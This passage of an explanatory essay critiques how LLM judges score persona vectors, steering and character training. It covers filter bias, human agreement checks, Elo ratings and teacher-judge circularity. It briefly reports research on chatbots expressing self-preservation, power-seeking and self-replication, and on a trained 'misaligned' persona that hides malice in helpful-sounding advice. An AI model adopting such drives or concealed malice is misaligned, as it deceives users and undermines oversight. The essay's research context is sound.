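The researchers use GPT-4.1-mini twice, first to help choose the texts from which they build the vector and later to score the vector's effects. A bias in how it rates evil can therefore affect both steps in the same direction. If it detects open violence more readily than quiet manipulation, the filter keeps more violent texts, the vector points towards violence, and the judge then gives the violent results high scores. The effect would look large even if human readers thought the vector had captured only one kind of evil.

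The filter also affects when a trait seems to appear. At the earliest points in pretraining, too few texts passed for the researchers to build a vector. They call their dates conservative because a trait may exist inside the model before the model can write a readable paragraph about it. The dates would have been later with a stricter judge and might have been earlier with a more lenient one.

Other distortions are much less likely. The judge sees the situation and the continuation but isn't told whether the researchers steered the model, so if steering changed nothing in the text, the steered and unsteered averages would differ only by chance. If the judge is equally lenient toward all texts, the leniency cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, unless scores reach the end of the scale. The judge also cannot move a text to the other side of the contrast, because the prompt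 determines the side and the judge only discards texts.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested two kinds of meaningless vector at the same strength: one pointing in a random direction, and one made from the same filtered texts with the "trait" and "opposite" labels shuffled. Both had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. The effect therefore depends on the contrast in the prompts. The same judge scored these controls, so they cannot show that readers would recognise the trait.

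The coherence filter applies to the texts used to build the vector, but incoherent texts can still count when the vector's effect is measured. Texts steered with the standard evil vector had an average coherence of 56, with a standard deviation of 24, so many must have fallen below 50. One printed example scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. It would have failed the filter, but its evil score raises the average as much as the same score from a fluent text would.

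### Coherence is also a judgment

Researchers need a coherence score because strong steering damages text. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two open models towards six characters and found that coherence collapsed as they increased the steering strength. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5% for five of the six characters, even where the text had become incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track the collapse either. The evidence for the collapse therefore comes mainly from GPT-4.1-mini's scores, which Izawa and colleagues report checking against human evaluations.

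To remedy this, they steered only three attention heads, small components within one layer, which gave a better balance between trait and coherence. The same judge scored both. Its definition of coherence excluded hallucinations, or invented facts, yet one of the six characters was a model that hallucinates. For that character, a stronger trait should by definition lower coherence, whatever else the method does to the writing.

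### The human check on extreme pairs

Moskvoretskii and colleagues had two people look at pairs of texts and compared their answers with the judge's. In every pair, the judge had scored one text below 20 for the trait and the other above 70.

| Trait | First person agreed with the judge | Second person agreed with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 28 of 30 pairs | 29 of 30 pairs |
| Sycophancy | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
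| Impoliteness | 28 of 30 | 37 of 38 |
| Humour | 26 of 30 | 79 of 92 |

For evil, the exact 95% confidence intervals for agreement are 78% to 99% for the first person and 83% to almost 100% for the second, clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. For humour, where the second person saw the most pairs, the interval is 77% to 92%, so some disagreement remains even on pairs of texts from opposite ends of the scale.

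Leaving out every text scored between 20 and 70 makes the test easy. A judge that could answer only 0 or 100 might pass it as well as one that measured fine differences. If the typical pair was 70 points apart, and the logarithm of the odds of agreement grows in proportion to the gap, then agreement on 28 of 30 pairs (odds of 14 to 1) would imply agreement on only about 59% of pairs that were 10 points apart. The assumption about the odds may be wrong, but the published check could not show whether it is. Distinguishing 59% agreement from guessing would take more than 200 pairs that were 10 points apart.

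How much this matters depends on how the scores are spread. The evil vector's average effect was 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 26.5. If steering left some texts unchanged and moved the rest by an equal amount, about 15% of the texts would have moved by roughly 74 points. Most of the evil effect may therefore come from texts that move from one end of the scale to the other, the difference that the two people confirmed.

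Humour is a harder case. Early in pretraining, a steered answer about how a refrigerator works scored 39.6, in the range the check left out. The claim that humour barely emerges by the end of pretraining depends on whether the judge can tell faintly funny texts from unfunny ones.

### A second judge

As another check, Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated part of the study with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both of the judge's roles. For each of the four traits, the vectors from the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least .93, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that their directions are unrelated.

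This is good evidence that the choice of judge barely changes the vector's direction. They also built evil vectors from three kinds of prompt: the description of Alex, a dialogue in which Alex speaks next, and a short story. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had similarities below .5 even with the same judge, so the kind of prompt mattered far more than the judge.

The filter seems to have more influence when it discards more pairs. With GPT-4.1-mini, 72% of the description pairs, 28% of the story pairs and 14% of the dialogue pairs passed. The similarity between the two judges' vectors fell in the same order, from .994 to .983 to .928.

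The scores for the steered texts were less stable. The table averages scores across three sets of test situations. Unsteered text scored under 2 with both judges, so the two columns are comparable.

| Source of the evil vector | GPT-4.1-mini, average increase | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 12.8 | 15.9 |
| Dialogue | 9.9 | 21.0 |
| Story | 12.2 | 15.3 |
| All three combined | 12.4 | 19.1 |

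The dialogue vector came last with one judge and first with the other. GPT-4.1-mini's four averages were close together, so its order may partly be chance. Every vector worked with both judges, and in that sense Moskvoretskii and colleagues are right that the two gave the same qualitative pattern. But the kind of prompt that worked best depended on the judge.

The spread of the scores suggests why the judges disagreed. When the dialogue vector steered dialogues, DeepSeek's scores averaged 47.8 with a standard deviation of 48.8. On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation for that average is about 50, which requires every score to be 0 or 100. DeepSeek was therefore scoring almost as if answering a yes-or-no question. GPT-4.1-mini's scores averaged about 20 in the same case, and the changes in its scores had a standard deviation of 29.3, so it used the middle of the scale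 more. Two judges could both pass the test on extreme pairs and still differ by nearly 28 points here.

The steered texts may have differed too, because the new judge also filtered the texts used to build the vector. Having both judges score the same steered texts would have shown how much of the gap came from the scoring alone.

### Facets of evil

The study also classified the kind of evil the model expressed. The psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end (instrumental), harm in response to a wounded ego (threatened egotism), harm in the name of a moral cause (idealism) and harm for pleasure (sadism). GPT-4.1 assigned texts to these roots with an average F1 of .82 against human labels, though this figure is based on very few texts.

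| Root of evil | Texts with the human label | Of these, found by the judge | Texts the judge labelled wrongly | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Instrumental | 13 | 9 | 2 | .75 |
| Idealism | 7 | 4 | 0 | .73 |
| Threatened egotism | 2 | 2 | 1 | .80 |

The judge found 21 of the 28 labels, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 89%. If it had missed one of the two cases of threatened egotism, the F1 for that root would have fallen to .50 and the average to about .74. The perfect result for sadism comes from six texts, so the judge's true rate of finding it could be as low as 54%. This matters because the study reports that sadism becomes more common early in pretraining.

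Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the judge reliable enough for analysing facets at scale but advise caution about idealism. The trait filter is a separate problem because the researchers looked for facets only in texts that GPT-4.1-mini had already classified as evil. If GPT-4.1-mini is less likely to classify characters as evil when they believe in a cause, the filter will remove idealists before GPT-4.1 can count them. Idealism was rare at every stage. The researchers suggest that their prompts partly explain such patterns, but the filter could also explain some of the rarity. People would have to label a sample of the rejected texts to find out.

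### Three judges for the same steered texts

The February 2026 paper *PERSONA* applied the same kind of pipeline to the Big Five, with one vector for each end of each trait. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B at four strengths, from −1 (suppressing the trait) through 0 (no steering) to +2, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the same replies. The table shows the lowest and highest of the three judges' averages for four of the ten vectors.

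| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive (high openness) | 40.1–43.5 | 62.9–65.0 | 87.2–89.1 | 95.5–96.8 |
| Careless (low conscientiousness) | 0.5–1.1 | 2.5–3.0 | 82.5–84.0 | 95.7–96.6 |
| Nervous (high neuroticism) | 6.2–7.0 | 12.8–13.5 | 45.1–46.0 | 96.5–97.0 |
| Self-interested (low agreeableness) | 4.5–5.0 | 7.5–8.0 | 12.2–13.0 | 20.5–21.1 |

Across all ten vectors and four strengths, the judges' averages never differed by more than 3.4 points. The judges' averages in Sunkavalli's audit of essays were much further apart, spanning at least 15% of the scale. In all three judges' scores, steering easily made the model careless but hardly made it self-interested, which the researchers attribute to safety training.

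Either of the other judges would have led to the same conclusions, so the results do not come from a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini. However, the paper compares averages, so the judges may have disagreed about individual replies. The studies of juries also found that judges from different companies share many of their errors.

The three judges also shared a rubric. A language model had written the rubric, the contrasting prompts and the test questions from the same description of each trait. If that description was a caricature, both the replies and the rubric would reflect it, a circularity that was also possible with the invented life stories. Li and colleagues found that the rating scale affects personality ratings, and rescoring with a fixed rubric cannot show how much the scores depend on its scale.

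Judges can also give consistent verdicts while missing changes in the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited texts in two ways, either preserving the quality the judge was supposed to assess or changing it slightly. Judges scored .945 for holding their verdict when they should, but only .319 for changing it when they should. The researchers conclude that high agreement between judges is not evidence of a valid evaluation. Strong steering probably makes changes much easier to detect than these small edits, so the result matters most when comparing similar steering strengths or similar methods.

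### What human ratings add

Human ratings can show whether the judges' shared standard matches what readers perceive. The three experts in *PERSONA* rated 200 replies from 1 to 5, and both model judges' average scores were within 0.1 points of the experts' on every trait. The judges therefore scored these texts about as strictly as the experts did.

The experts did not rate the replies behind the 0–100 scores. They rated texts from different questions, adapted from a personality questionnaire, and the results do not fully match. On the 0–100 scale, GPT-4.1-mini's average score across the four strengths was 46 for careless replies and 11 for self-interested ones. On the human-rated texts, with the same four strengths, the experts rated careless replies slightly lower than self-interested ones, at 2.22 against 2.38. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them there, at 2.15 against 2.35, so the discrepancy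 probably comes from the questions or the scale. Changing the judge would not have revealed it, and the human ratings do not confirm that carelessness is much easier to induce than self-interest.

When people rate the same texts as the judge, researchers can check separately whether the two agree on the order of the methods and on the size of the differences between them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test in which 23 people scored 296 replies on the judge's scale from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed a concept, whether they were on topic and how fluent they were. People and the judge ranked all five methods in the same order, and both gave the best one a combined score of 1.01, but its lead over the second-best method was 0.51 points in one set of ratings and 0.35 in the other. The judge was stricter than people about fluency, so a claim about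 how much a method damages the writing would depend on who rated it.

Comparing pairs of answers can reveal small steering effects that scores for single answers miss. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a model's answers about climate policy towards values such as social justice. Scores for single answers detected almost none of the change in emphasis (R² below .03), so they asked judges which of two answers emphasised a value more, for both the targeted values and the others. With the usual vectors, judges chose the steered answer 55.2% of the time on the intended value and 49.4% on the others, a difference of about 6 points. A study that scores only the target trait cannot show whether steering changed that trait alone or others as well, so the evil scores for OLMo-3 are incomplete in this respect.

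Without human ratings, a persona vector can become the standard for judging people's predictions. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built vectors with the same filter, using a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the prompts. Eighty people then designed chatbots for emotional support and predicted how strongly each trait would show. The researchers compared these predictions with the vectors' scores for the chatbots' instructions and concluded that people had misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in the vectors' scores. For example, when the researchers varied the requested level of hallucination, that level explained only 34% of the variation in the hallucination vector's scores. Independent readers' ratings of the chatbots' replies would show whether people's predictions or the vectors' scores were more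 accurate.

For a study like the one on OLMo-3, researchers could draw 40 texts from each fifth of the judge's scale, mix steered and unsteered texts, and have three people rate each one without knowing its source. This would take 600 ratings, fewer than the 906 that Contreras collected, and would show whether human readers see a difference between texts scored 40 and 60. Readers could also rate extra random samples from each condition, to measure the steering effect by human judgment. Including texts that the filter rejected would show which kinds of evil the judge had kept out of the vector.

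## Pairwise judging in character training

Character training changes a model's writing lastingly, whereas steering changes it only while researchers add the vector. Developers continue a chatbot's training on examples of a particular personality until it writes that way without instructions. Anthropic added this step with its Claude 3 models in 2024. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* includes Anthropic's explanation that the work depends on human researchers closely checking how each trait affects the model's behaviour. Researchers outside AI companies have given much of this checking to model judges, often asking them which of two options a text fits better.

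### Comparisons labelled by a model

Anthropic's researchers had already used a model to compare replies for character traits. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wanted to discourage chatbots from expressing five traits: desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of their own, and an appetite for risk. They generated questions that might bring out each trait and had a chatbot write two replies to every question. They then gave a "feedback" model the question, the replies (marked A and B) and a principle for choosing between them, drawn at random from four they had written for that trait.

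The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each answer, so the labels kept some information about how close the choice was. If A had a probability of .3 and B had .1, the label was 75% for A and 25% for B. They then trained a preference model on these labels. It scores a single reply, and its scores can then guide a chatbot's training.

They also built a preference model from a much broader principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and used it to train a chatbot. A model labelled the training data, but crowdworkers compared the finished chatbot with others for helpfulness and harmlessness as part of the evaluation.

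### Training three models towards 11 personas

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas. Some were styles, such as sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant. Others concerned values, including a "loving" persona with deep care for all living beings and a misaligned one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Each persona had a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements.

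The training had two stages. In the first, a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The smaller student model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then trained the student with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more probable and the other less probable. The teacher's reply was always the preferred one.

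In the second stage, the student generated 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it further on these texts, hoping it would pick up details that the short constitution left out.

### A hidden choice between two traits

Maiya and colleagues tested what a model does when it has a choice, instead of relying on models' self-reports. They listed 144 single-word traits, such as "pedantic", "supportive" and "stoic", and drew two at random. They told the model to pick one, answer in that manner and not mention which it had picked. The model then replied to a prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT.

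GLM 4.5 Air, now acting as the judge, read the reply and decided which of the two traits the model had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such judgments to rate the traits and compared the ratings before and after training. They call the result the model's revealed preferences.

The judge has to name one of the two traits even when the reply shows neither. Suppose the options are "concise" and "ethical" and the user wants help with a spreadsheet formula. A short, correct answer looks concise whichever trait the model picked, because the question gives the model no occasion to be ethical. Over many prompts, this would raise the rating for "concise" relative to "ethical". The ratings therefore measure which traits the judge can see in the replies, which is close to trait expression but may differ from what the model "prefers".

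Maiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with three different instructions, telling the model to pick the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or either trait at random. The random version is a check, because truly random choices would give all 144 traits about the same rating. Any pattern in the ratings must then come from something else, such as a default style that shows through whatever trait the model is playing.

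### From judgments to Elo ratings

The researchers converted the judgments into ratings with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Here the traits are the players, and a trait wins when the judge decides that the model chose it. The system first predicts the result from the two current ratings:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

It then moves each rating according to how surprising the result was. The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps:

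new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

Suppose "gentle" has a rating of 1100 and "arrogant" has 1000. The expected score of "gentle" is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or .64. With K set to 32, a common value in chess, a win for "gentle" raises its rating by 32 × .36, or 11.5 points, to 1111.5 and lowers that of "arrogant" to 988.5. A win for "arrogant" is less likely and would move both ratings by 20.5 points, to 1079.5 and 1020.5. One trait always gains what the other loses, so the average over all traits never changes.

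The order of the judgments affects Elo ratings, because each update starts from the ratings left by the previous one. If every set of ratings comes from 25,000 judgments, each trait takes part in about 350 comparisons. With K at 32, roughly 90% of a trait's final rating would depend on its last 50 comparisons, and chance alone would typically move the rating about 50 points up or down. A smaller K would reduce this noise.

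Elo suits results that arrive one at a time, and Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* present it for that use. The slides also cover maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the ratings that best fit all the comparisons at once. Researchers who already have all their judgments can use this method so that the order of the comparisons doesn't affect the ratings.

### How judging errors pull ratings together

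Judges sometimes name the wrong trait. If these errors are random, they don't favour any trait, but they make the model's preferences look weaker than they are. Let p be the share of cases in which the model really chooses trait A, and e the judge's error rate:

share of cases the judge gives to A = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If the model chooses A 80% of the time and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the judge picks A 68% of the time (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2). The table applies the formula to other cases and shows the gap between two ratings that would predict each share.

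| True choice rate for A | Rate after 20% random errors | True gap in ratings | Gap after errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 68% | 241 | 131 |
| 95% | 77% | 512 | 210 |
| 100% | 80% | No limit | 241 |

Strong preferences suffer most. A model that always chose A would seem to choose it only 80% of the time.

Choosing by position has the same effect. The prompt lists the two traits as Choice 1 and Choice 2. If their order was random, and a model took the first in 40% of cases and followed its preference in the rest, a true 80% preference would again appear as 68%. Nobody could tell from the ratings whether the judge had made mistakes or the model had chosen by position.

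Judge errors can distort a before-and-after comparison because training can change how often they occur. Character-trained models express traits more vividly, which should make them easier to judge. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time both before and after training, but the judge's error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the observed share would rise from 62% to 74% and the rating gap from 85 to 182 points. The model would appear to have developed much stronger preferences, although its traits had only become easier to identify.

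### What changed after training

Maiya and colleagues found that the ratings changed in the directions expected from the constitutions. The "loving" persona and the "flourishing" persona, which puts the good of humanity first, both scored lower on traits such as "arrogant". The flourishing persona also became more ethical and less sycophantic, and the loving one became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful.

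Elo ratings are relative, so some traits must fall whenever others rise. The constitutions describe only the behaviour the researchers wanted, and the researchers take the fall in opposite traits as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. A fall alone is not evidence of this, but which traits fell furthest is informative. For the loving persona, a drop in arrogance makes sense.

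Before training, the three models had quite different profiles. Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma's highest-rated trait under one version of the instruction was "anxious". The rank correlation between the models' trait ratings averaged .44 before training and .87 after training with the loving constitution. The ratings also became more spread out for all three models. The researchers conclude that the models became more "opinionated" and converged on a similar character.

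Some convergence is very likely, since all three students learned to imitate the same teacher. But the rise from .44 to .87 probably overstates the convergence, because the ratings were bunched more closely before training, which makes a correlation more sensitive to noise. For example, if the ratings before training had a reliability of .6, Spearman's correction would raise .44 to about .73. Splitting the judgments in half, as Contreras did with his human ratings, would show what the reliability was.

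The training procedure may also have effects unrelated to the persona. *Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2026) adapted the same procedure to raise or lower each Big Five trait. It also trained a control model whose constitution told it not to vary on any of the five, and the model's behaviour still changed. When a user wrongly accused Llama 3.1 8B of a mistake, the control training changed how often it apologised almost as much as training for high agreeableness did. Comparing a model before and after character training therefore mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of the procedure.

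### Coherence judged in both orders

Maiya and colleagues also used GLM 4.5 Air to compare whole replies. They gave it pairs of replies to the same 500 prompts, one from a fully trained model and one from an alternative, and asked which was more coherent, given the persona. Since judges often favour a reply because of its position, they asked again with the order reversed and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same. The table shows how often the fully trained model won.

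| Alternative | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution in the prompt, no training | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| First training stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The standard errors range from 2.4 to 6.8 points, so only the result for Gemma against prompting could easily be due to chance. The researchers found that, with only a prompt, Gemma already plays a persona with less exaggeration than the other two models.

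Discarding verdicts that flip when the order is swapped removes the effect of position, and it can also remove some random error. If a judge had a 70% chance of being right each time, independently, its two verdicts would match in 58% of pairs, and 84% of those matching verdicts would be right. In practice, a judge that misreads a pair in one order will often misread it in the other, so the gain is smaller. The filter does not remove preferences that don't depend on position, such as one for familiar wording.

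The filter also changes what the win rate means. Suppose the trained model wins 30 of 100 pairs in both orders, the alternative wins 10 in both, and the verdict flips with the order for the other 60. The trained model then wins 75% of the pairs that remain after filtering. Counting each flip as a tie gives 60%, which better describes what a user would notice. Researchers who report a filtered win rate should also report the share of pairs that the filter removed.

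### The persona classifier

The study tested how deeply a model had absorbed its persona with a classifier instead of GLM's verdicts. The researchers trained the classifier, built on a small language model called ModernBERT, to identify which of the 11 personas a reply came from, and labelled each training example with the persona they had been aiming for. They then added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to the prompts and checked whether the classifier could still identify the persona. On average, it did so better for the character-trained models than for the prompted or steered ones.

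In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". After the first stage of training alone, the classifier's F1 was .79 for Llama, .66 for Qwen and .84 for Gemma. After both stages, it was .95, .86 and .95. Guessing among the 11 personas would score about .09.

These results depend less on GLM than the trait ratings do, but the students' style still comes from GLM's replies. The classifier also learned from the models' own replies in each persona, so it can recognise a sarcastic model by any habit that distinguishes it from the other ten, even one that no reader would call sarcastic. It has no option for an ordinary assistant's reply, so it assigns a persona even to a reply that shows none.

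*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* later found that personas were less evident outside the kind of chat prompts used in training. The drop varied between personas, and the author calls the evidence modest.

### One model as teacher and judge

GLM 4.5 Air wrote the replies that the students imitated, and it then judged the students' traits and coherence. Training made the students write more like GLM, which could have favoured them in the judging. This would not be self-preference in the strict sense, because GLM never judged its own text.

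First, the teacher's version of a trait becomes the standard for measuring it. If GLM expresses love by validating every feeling and praising every question, the students learn to do the same, and GLM judges their replies to be loving. The trait ratings would rise even if human readers found those replies cloying.

Second, judges tend to favour text that is predictable to them, and imitating GLM should make the students' text more predictable to GLM. This could raise the win rates for coherence against prompting and steering, where only the trained model had learned from GLM's replies. It is a weaker explanation for why the fully trained models won 75% to 88% of pairs against models from the first training stage, since both had learned from GLM by then. Human readers would probably also agree with many of the verdicts against steering, since the published example of steered text turns into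 long strings of hyphenated capitals.

Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their use of model judges may introduce bias and circularity, and write that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings.

Baines and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a teacher and report that the trained models behaved essentially the same as those trained with GLM. However, they ran their full set of tests only on Llama 3.1 8B with GLM as the teacher. For other teachers they used two multiple-choice tests, one of personality and one of general knowledge, which don't measure whether readers or another judge would see the same character in the models' writing.

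*Persona Cartography* may also have used different models as teacher and judge. According to *The teacher screen*, a page on an unsigned project wiki, the judge was Qwen3-235B, and the separation was deliberate. The paper's abstract describes the judge as calibrated against a human-validated panel, which is a better safeguard than a change of model alone.

### The same judge on nine frontier models

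Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, applied the hidden-choice test to nine commercial and open models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used the same 144 traits, with GLM 4.5 Air as the judge. They collected 10,256 replies from each model, which gave about 142 comparisons per trait. They left out the post-trained GLM models because of the risk of self-preference.

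The models' rankings were similar, with rank correlations averaging .763 and ranging from .636 to .906. All the models favoured traits such as "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" and avoided traits such as "sycophantic" and "remorseful". They come from nine developers and shared no persona, so the .87 that Maiya and colleagues found after training looks less exceptional. Part of the similarity in both studies could come from the judge. If GLM tends to judge any orderly reply "structured", it will rate that trait highly for every modern chatbot.

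Krishna and colleagues locate each model's distinct personality in the middle of the trait ranking. They report that the models differ most there and agree most about the traits at the top and bottom. Judging error alone would produce some of this pattern. Ratings crowd together in the middle, so an error of 20 points can move a trait past many others there but past few at either end. A trait with an average rank near the top also cannot rank low in many models. Some of the differences in the middle are real, since "poetic" varied more than most traits, but repeating the test on the same model would show how much of the variation is noise.

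The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is more convincing. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th place, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" became the highest-rated trait. Users had complained that the newer models were colder and more mechanical, so the ratings match a change that people noticed independently. This is evidence that the method can detect large differences between models. Krishna and colleagues accept that their results depend on the judge.

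### Checking the judge with assigned traits, people and a second model

The cheapest check would use the same instructions with one change. Researchers could tell the model which of the two traits to adopt, so that they know the right answer, and count how often the judge names it. Doing this before and after training would show whether the judge's error rate had changed. They could then correct the observed rates:

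true rate = (observed rate − e) ÷ (1 − 2 × e)

If the judge has an error rate of 20%, an observed rate of 68% corrects to (.68 − .20) ÷ (1 − 2 × .20), or 80%. This correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions, so traits such as "ethical", which many prompts give no chance to show, would need a separate error rate for each direction.

A second judge from another company could relabel all 25,000 replies. If its ratings matched GLM's, judging habits specific to GLM would not explain the results, though clichés common to both models still could.

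Only human readers can test for those clichés. They could read each reply without knowing which model wrote it, then say which of the two traits fits better or that neither does. If a judge agreed with the readers on 80% of 400 replies, the margin of error would be about 4 points. Half of the replies should come from untrained models, because the main claim is about what changes with training.

### Choosing between two options or giving a number

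A forced choice rules out leniency and central tendency, because a judge cannot score both options too high or give everything a 3. It can also reveal smaller differences than separate scores do, as it did with the steered answers about climate policy.

The main disadvantage is that Elo ratings are only relative. If training made a model express all 144 traits twice as strongly, the ratings could stay the same. An Elo rating of 1200 for "warm" means that "warm" usually beats the other traits on the list. It does not measure whether users will find the chatbot warm. Adding 20 more traits that resemble "warm" would change the rating even if the model stayed the same.

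Baines and colleagues instead had a judge score each Big Five trait from −4 to 4. These scores show the level of each trait and allow several traits to rise together, but unlike Elo ratings, they have a fixed minimum and maximum. The untrained Llama model already scored 2 for openness, so the judge could record an increase of at most 2 points but a decrease of up to 6.

Including the untrained model in comparisons gives them a fixed reference point, which makes changes easier to interpret. *Side Effects of Character Training* uses a version of this method, rating models against each of the 11 constitutions in turn, subtracting the untrained model's Elo score, and estimating the uncertainty by resampling. Because every persona has a score on every constitution, the results can show, for example, that a model told to be humorous has also become less loving. These scores still come from models,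 so they do not show whether people would notice the changes.
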